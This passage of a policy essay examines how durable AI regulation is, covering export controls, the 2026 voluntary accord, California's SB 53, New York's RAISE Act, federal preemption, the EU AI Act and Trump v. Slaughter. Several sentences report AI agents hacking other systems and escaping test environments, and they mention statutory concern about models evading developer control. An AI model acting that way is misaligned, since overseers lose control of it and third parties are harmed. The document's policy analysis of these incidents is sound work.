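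The June order's disclaimer about licensing did not prevent this, because it applied only to that order's provisions and not to the department's other powers. Export-control law lets officials require a licence before certain technology reaches foreigners. Developers sell models over the internet to customers in many countries, so a limit on exports can also take a model away from Americans.

The administration kept two of a leading developer's products off the market for nineteen days, although it had abolished Biden's reporting duties and opposed mandatory rules for AI. Biden's order would have required the developer to file reports, but it gave nobody the power to withdraw a model.

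This kind of power survives elections because it sits in a statute that every administration inherits, but how each administration will use it is unpredictable. A Democratic president could use the same law against a model that Trump's officials thought harmless, or never use it at all. The law also gives developers little guidance, because they cannot tell in advance which abilities will lead officials to act. Officials can act quickly under it, which helps in an emergency but also lets them move quickly against a company they dislike for other reasons.

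### The September accord

Hacking incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic increased pressure on the administration that summer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports these figures in its coverage of a White House meeting on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections.

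At that meeting Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both original signers in 2023, did not sign. The companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

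The accord at first contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by its board committee. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

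These promises are still easier to check than those of 2023, because a company either has an auditor on New Year's Day or does not. It is much less clear what the auditor will examine and whether the public will see the results. The commitment may also have added little to what two of the signers already planned. Before the meeting, OpenAI's Sam Altman had welcomed Amodei's plan for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" and promised to do the same, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

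A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC to lead it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents.

The FTC's involvement could matter because the commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it has often done with privacy policies. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the FTC. A case against a company that ignored the accord would depend on whether the commission was willing to embarrass one of the president's partners.

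### California and New York

Companies cannot simply abandon a duty that a legislature has imposed. In 2024, California's legislature passed a strict AI bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a milder one, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

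SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the act defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The dangers it lists include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

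Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company, which rules about release would not cover. The act also protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

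Under California's act, a developer writes its own framework, and the state does not decide whether it is good enough. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including any failure to follow the framework, which in effect makes some voluntary promises enforceable. The developer may still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the act would allow a change like the one Anthropic made in February 2026.

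New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The revised act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

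Both laws' threshold of 10^26 operations could miss a dangerous new model, because better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. California asks one of its agencies to recommend updated definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

General laws apply to AI developers as well. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face incident that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 directly, but private parties can use it to support other claims, and such cases do not depend on who wins an election.

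### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate removed that clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it found too burdensome and withhold some broadband grants from the states that had them. He also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state rules.

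An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids what the state did. The FCC can override states only where Congress has given it power over the subject, which was the problem it had with California's net neutrality law. The threat to withhold broadband money may have more effect, particularly on poorer states that have not yet passed AI laws.

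In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would give frontier developers federal duties and, in exchange, suspend some state laws for three years. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Trahan about the draft a week later in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

The duties would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Independent organisations would work inside these companies to carry out audits and tests, and states could ask to see the findings. Employees punished by their company for reporting a violation could get their jobs back, with double back pay. The draft would also raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $15 million to $100 million a year, but Congress would have to approve the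 money separately.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models. They could still regulate what happens once a model is released, and could still apply general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Most of SB 53 would probably be suspended, because it concerns how a developer assesses and controls its models. The report that California requires with each new model might survive, since the developer publishes it at release. Trahan accepts that the line between development and release is hard to draw, and says the draft was published partly to find where it fails.

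If Congress had passed the bill in 2026, the suspension would end in December 2029. Trahan wants the expiry date to force Congress to revisit the law. It would fall in the first year of the next president's term, so a new administration and a new Congress would negotiate the replacement. If they failed to agree, the states could enforce their laws again, while the federal duties would presumably continue. That outcome suits people who want strict rules, so the industry would have the stronger reason to negotiate.

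Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, the trade-union federation AFL-CIO and some of Trahan's fellow Democrats objected to the preemption. Several Democrats, including Ted Lieu, who had led a task force on AI with Obernolte, said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called an earlier set of bipartisan AI proposals obsolete and described consensus as "elusive".

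### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, carries much larger fines. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

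| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the safety duties |
| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
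| **Enforceable from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over agents that got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers that kind of testing.

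European legislators have already softened other parts of the act. Its strictest duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed these duties to December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

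Ursula von der Leyen was Commission president both when the Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay, and no party had won an election on a promise to repeal the act. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. The European Parliament and the national governments both had to agree to the change, and they did so in about eight months.

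The Omnibus loosened parts of the act, but it kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which took effect on 2 December. The larger danger to the frontier rules may be weak enforcement. Only the Commission enforces them, and if it wanted better relations with Washington, it could investigate slowly and fine nobody without any change to the act.

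### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lawmakers and aides told Reuters that the party plans bills to require independent testing of advanced models, clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, and protect households from electricity costs caused by data centres (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Trahan will push the testing and liability bills. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

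Most of these bills will need Republican votes to reach sixty in the Senate, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

Some Republicans want AI legislation. Giella describes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down and would let federal officials step in when a system causes harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also bipartisan, would have NIST write standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. But in September the Senate blocked a bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency shutdown mechanism. These bills, like the Sanders bill, will expire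 if they do not pass by early January.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect. A crisis could build enough support to overcome a veto, and Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. The second method has a precedent. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Congress overrode him because members of both parties cared more about passing the bill than about avoiding a fight with a departing president. When the new Congress meets, he will have two years left in office, so Republicans will have more to lose by defying him.

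Preemption may be the most likely basis for a deal. Trump's administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws and cannot do it without Congress, while Trahan has said she will accept preemption in return for the strongest possible federal standard. Her bargaining position has improved since June because New York's law takes effect on 1 January and her party will set the agenda in both chambers. If more states pass strict laws, companies should be willing to concede more to get a single federal law.

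Congressional committees can demand documents and call witnesses without the president's consent. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, and other Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and list the times their AI had done things its designers did not intend. In January they will be able to back those requests with subpoenas.

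## What research finds about which laws last

Any AI law that Congress passes before January 2029 will need either Donald Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so both parties will have had a hand in it. Political scientists who have followed large numbers of laws have found that laws shaped by both parties tend, if anything, to be shorter-lived than laws a single party forced through, contrary to what most people would expect.

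### Amendments, cuts and repeals

Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) examines how soon Congress amended significant federal laws. It finds that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. A united majority can write the policy it wants and protect it, while a compromise leaves each side with clauses it would like to remove.

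According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, their later research found that laws last longer when they are simple and provoke little opposition. A law therefore seems most likely to last when one party has full control and the other hardly resists the bill. The Hepburn Act of 1906, which separated railroads from coal, met both conditions. A separation law for AI would probably be complicated and divisive. The same research found that such laws are more likely to end up in court, as are laws passed under divided government.

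The banking cases don't follow this pattern closely. Congress passed the Bank Holding Company Act under divided government in 1956, and it has lasted seventy years. The researchers counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, so that act would look unstable because of the 1970 and 1987 changes that closed gaps in it. Section 20 of the Glass-Steagall Act would look stable until 1999, because the Fed weakened it without any amendment.

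Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes rather than laws, examining all 2,059 established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered and ended programmes at a higher rate after control passed to the other party. The rate spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, when Republicans had also just won the Senate.

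New programmes are the most vulnerable. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, citing this research, told the Niskanen Center that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two fifths would do so within the decade. The research mostly covered spending programmes, so the figures are weak evidence about a ban on owning two businesses, which costs the Treasury almost nothing. They are more relevant to the bodies that would enforce such a ban, such as the small government centre that tests AI models.

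Ragusa and Birkhead study outright repeal in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015). They built a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012 by searching old newspapers and reference books, as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) explains. They argue that the strength of the majority party matters more to repeals than to the passage of new laws. In their later book, *Congress in Reverse*, they conclude that repeals are most common when a party agrees on the issue and has just regained Congress after a long time in the minority. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2017 but disagreed about health care, and their attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act failed in the Senate, 49 to 51.

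This finding fits two repeals in the history of structural separation. Republicans won the House in 1994 after forty years in the minority, and within five years Congress had ended the AT&T decree and repealed two sections of the Glass-Steagall Act. But most Democrats voted for both changes, so the new majority only partly explains them. Democrats will take over in January 2027 after only four years out of power in the House and two in the Senate, so the finding suggests a wave of repeals is less likely.

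None of these researchers separated structural rules from conduct rules, so their work can't show which last longer. It does show that turnover matters even for statutes, and that the way Congress passes a law affects how long it survives.

*The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation on provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, links durability to lengthy deliberation, review by several committees, and a vote well before the end of the session. Durable laws also tend to exclude provisions unrelated to their main subject. Attaching AI rules to the annual defence bill may be the easiest way to get them past a veto, but it goes against nearly all of these practices.

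### Laws that create their own defenders

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a reform's survival depends on what happens after it becomes law. A reform lasts when companies and workers reorganise around it and would lose money if it ended. His clearest example of a lasting reform is airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares and scheduled the closure of the agency that had set them. New airlines entered, older ones built large hub airports, and by the mid-1980s the agency no longer existed to resume its old role.

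The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, eroded. Congress lowered tax rates and paid for it by closing special tax breaks, but few companies had made investments that depended on those breaks staying closed. Lobbyists asked for new breaks, and Congress gradually granted them.

A completed separation should therefore last longer than a promised one, but the new companies will defend only the parts they like. The regional telephone companies did not want to rejoin AT&T in the 1980s, but they spent years lobbying against the limits on what they could sell. An independent AWS might likewise want to stay independent but train AI models again. So the ban on re-entering a market is likely to be the weakest part of any separation law.

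Conduct rules can create defenders too. If a law required model companies to treat all their customers alike, coding startups would build products that depended on it. A law requiring outside audits would create audit firms that wanted to keep it, although they could want the work without wanting the audits to be thorough.

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that a party can make a law hard to reverse by changing who has political power later, for example by strengthening a friendly interest group or weakening a hostile one. This can have much the same effect as a formal obstacle such as a constitutional clause or a supermajority requirement, which is what lawyers usually mean by entrenchment. When Wisconsin's Republicans restricted public-sector unions in 2011, they weakened organisations that helped Democrats win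 elections, which made the law harder to reverse.

On this view, the payments to the public might be the most durable part of the Sanders bill. The bill cites Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund for decades, including $1,000 each in 2025. Americans who received a similar payment from AI companies would object if Congress stopped it. That protection is limited, though, because the bill would let Congress decide each year how to spend the money. The bill would also give the whole population a financial interest in AI profits, which might make voters more protective of the fund and less supportive of safety rules that reduced its value.

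Compromises that help a bill pass can make the law easier to dismantle later. Scheffler (2024) calls this an "enactment-entrenchment tradeoff" and finds several examples in the Affordable Care Act, parts of which Congress repealed before they took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans. Congress passed it in 2010 with a start date of 2018, postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019. The delay made the tax easier to accept but gave opponents nine years to organise while nobody depended on it.

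### The Congressional Review Act

Agency rules face an extra risk because Congress can cancel recent ones by simple majority if the president agrees. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress, which then has 60 working days to pass a resolution against it. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, and the agency cannot reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form without a new law.

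Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so the act matters mainly soon after the presidency changes party. If Congress receives a rule too late in a session, the next Congress gets a new period to review it. In 2024 the cut-off fell in August, so every rule that Joe Biden's agencies finished in roughly their last five months was open to repeal.

Before 2017, Congress had used the Congressional Review Act successfully only once, to cancel a rule on workplace injuries in 2001. It cancelled 15 rules in 2017 under Trump, three in 2021 under Biden, and 22 in 2025 under Trump again. One of those cancelled in 2017 was an FCC rule that required internet providers to get customers' permission before sharing sensitive data such as browsing histories. The three rules cancelled in 2021 dated from Trump's first term, so the act can also undo deregulation. Democratic senators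 tried to use it in 2018 to reverse the repeal of net neutrality.

Very few of these 40 rules concerned ownership. The closest was a rule on how one bank regulator reviews mergers. Agencies seldom issue structural rules, so this is weak evidence that such rules are safer.

Biden's Commerce Department proposed its AI reporting rule after the act's August cut-off and never finished it. If it had finished the rule, the new Congress could have struck it down within weeks. The act would then have barred the department from writing a similar rule, leaving the next Democratic president worse off than if Biden had done nothing.

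### Independent commissions and *Trump v. Slaughter*

A statute that lasts still needs someone to enforce it. Congress tried to protect some enforcers from presidents by creating commissions with several members, long overlapping terms and seats for both parties. The first modern example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, created by the 1887 law that banned railroads from favouring some shippers. The Federal Trade Commission followed in 1914. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, usually three from the president's party and two from the other, and the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

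In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had unlawfully dismissed an FTC commissioner without cause.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts wrote that the FTC now makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that all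 of this is executive power.

The decision directly covers only the FTC, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The main exception is the Federal Reserve. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow because it faulted the administration for not letting the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case first. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only an agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt.

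The old protection against dismissal had a limited effect. When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. Her resignation opened a seat for a Republican, so his party would soon have had a majority without any dismissals. The FCC's net neutrality votes also followed the president's party every time. Independence delayed a change of policy by some months and kept two people inside the agency who could object in public. Justice Elena Kagan warned in 2025 that dismissals might extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

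Nor does independence necessarily protect a rule, as the Fed's weakening of the Glass-Steagall Act shows.

### The Sanders commission after the ruling

Sanders introduced his bill eleven days before the Court decided *Slaughter*. Under the bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's half-stake in every large AI company. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, the same limit that the Court then struck down for the FTC.

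A court would probably treat the commission's work as executive power and strike out the protection, because the commission would sit inside the Treasury, hold government property, and use its shareholder votes to promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare. The Court did leave room for offices that hold no executive power, and Sanders's lawyers could argue that the commission is different because it would act as a shareholder, without writing rules or suing anyone.

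The clause that limits any one party to four seats is in a better position, because the Court didn't decide in *Slaughter* whether such limits are lawful. But the clause would do little by itself, because a president could dismiss the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, and the bill sets no quorum. Replacements would have to come from the congressional leaders' lists, which would give Congress some influence. Roberts's statement that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people "with whom he cannot work" suggests that presidents would challenge the lists too.

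Control of the fund could therefore change in a day instead of gradually over five-year terms. The bill would let the directors the commission chose for AI companies put public goals ahead of profit without being sued for it. A president who disliked a company's politics could use those directors to punish it. The bill limits this somewhat by requiring the commission to publish its votes every quarter and forbidding it to coordinate competitors.

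The separation would depend on the FTC, whose commissioners the president can now dismiss. The bill offers some protection by saying that the FTC "shall require" each company to separate within 90 days. Judges can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires by a fixed date, though they usually leave ordinary enforcement decisions to the agency. But a court could hardly stop the FTC from reading "held by" loosely and declaring that every company had complied. The bill also sets no penalty for companies that fail to separate and doesn't authorise states or private parties to sue.

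A president has already delayed a sale that Congress tried to force. In April 2024 large majorities of both parties passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. On his first day back in office, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law, and he extended that order several times. A sale closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with a 19.9% stake, just below the 20% at which the law treated a company as foreign-controlled.

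The TikTok law was structural, statutory and popular in Congress, but a president still delayed it for a year. It may have worked eventually partly because it set very large fines for app stores that carried TikTok, and a later attorney general could have tried to collect them.

Jayapal's framework has the same weakness as the Sanders bill. A president could probably dismiss the leaders of her proposed Charter Authority at will.

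### Voting rules that favour enforcement

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit a president's control through procedural rules, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. The minority party usually holds two of a commission's five seats, so a four-vote requirement would force the majority to win over at least one minority commissioner.

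A general requirement of this kind would backfire for a separation law, because a commission that couldn't act would suit a president who wanted the law ignored. A better design would let a bare majority enforce the law and require four votes only to grant a waiver or extend a deadline. If the president emptied the minority's seats, nobody could grant a waiver. No court has ruled on a scheme like this, but the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

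### Enforcers a president cannot dismiss

Private lawsuits don't depend on officials' willingness to enforce the law. American antitrust law already lets injured companies sue for three times their losses. But a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of its own. A startup whose AI supplier slowed its service could show one, while someone who feared that an untested model might help a terrorist generally could not. Private lawsuits therefore work better for enforcing separations and nondiscrimination rules than for enforcing safety testing.

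State attorneys general can also act when federal officials won't, and the fifty of them will not all change party at the same election. In 1988 the FTC allowed the supermarket chain American Stores to buy a rival after it agreed to sell some shops. California thought this was too lenient and sued, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that a state can ask a judge to undo a merger by ordering a divestiture.

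State power is safest when it doesn't rely on federal permission. In May 2025 Congress voted under the Congressional Review Act to cancel waivers that let California set stricter car emissions standards, although the Government Accountability Office had concluded that the waivers were not rules under the Act.

Federal judges serve for life, and *Slaughter* doesn't affect them. A separation statute could require each company to agree on a plan with the FTC and have a judge adopt it as a court order. A new administration that wanted to abandon the plan would then have to persuade the judge. The drawback is that a judge would have to supervise each AI company for a long time, as Judge Greene did with the telephone companies.

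### Expiry dates and deadlines

An expiry date favours whoever would rather the law ended. The federal ban on assault weapons passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The income tax cuts of 2001 were also due to expire, but millions of taxpayers would have noticed their taxes going up, and in January 2013 Congress made most of the cuts permanent. A structural separation whose benefits are spread thinly across the public looks more like the weapons ban. Drafters who want strict rules would do better to put the expiry date on what industry gets in return, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft does by suspending state laws for only three years.

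Divestiture deadlines also affect whether companies prepare to divest. According to Grantome's summary of the research on amendments, a company that expects Congress to repeal a law has little reason to spend money complying with it. With a four-year deadline, Amazon would have one more election before it had to sell its cloud business, so it could reasonably wait in the hope of repeal.

Spinning off a business is usually the quickest way to meet a short deadline because it needs no buyer. AT&T finished handing its local companies to shareholders sixteen months after Greene approved the plan and ten months before the next presidential election. If Congress passed an AI separation law in the summer of 2029 and allowed eighteen months, the companies would have to finish by early 2031. That would leave more than a year and a half for lawsuits and late compliance before the November 2032 election.
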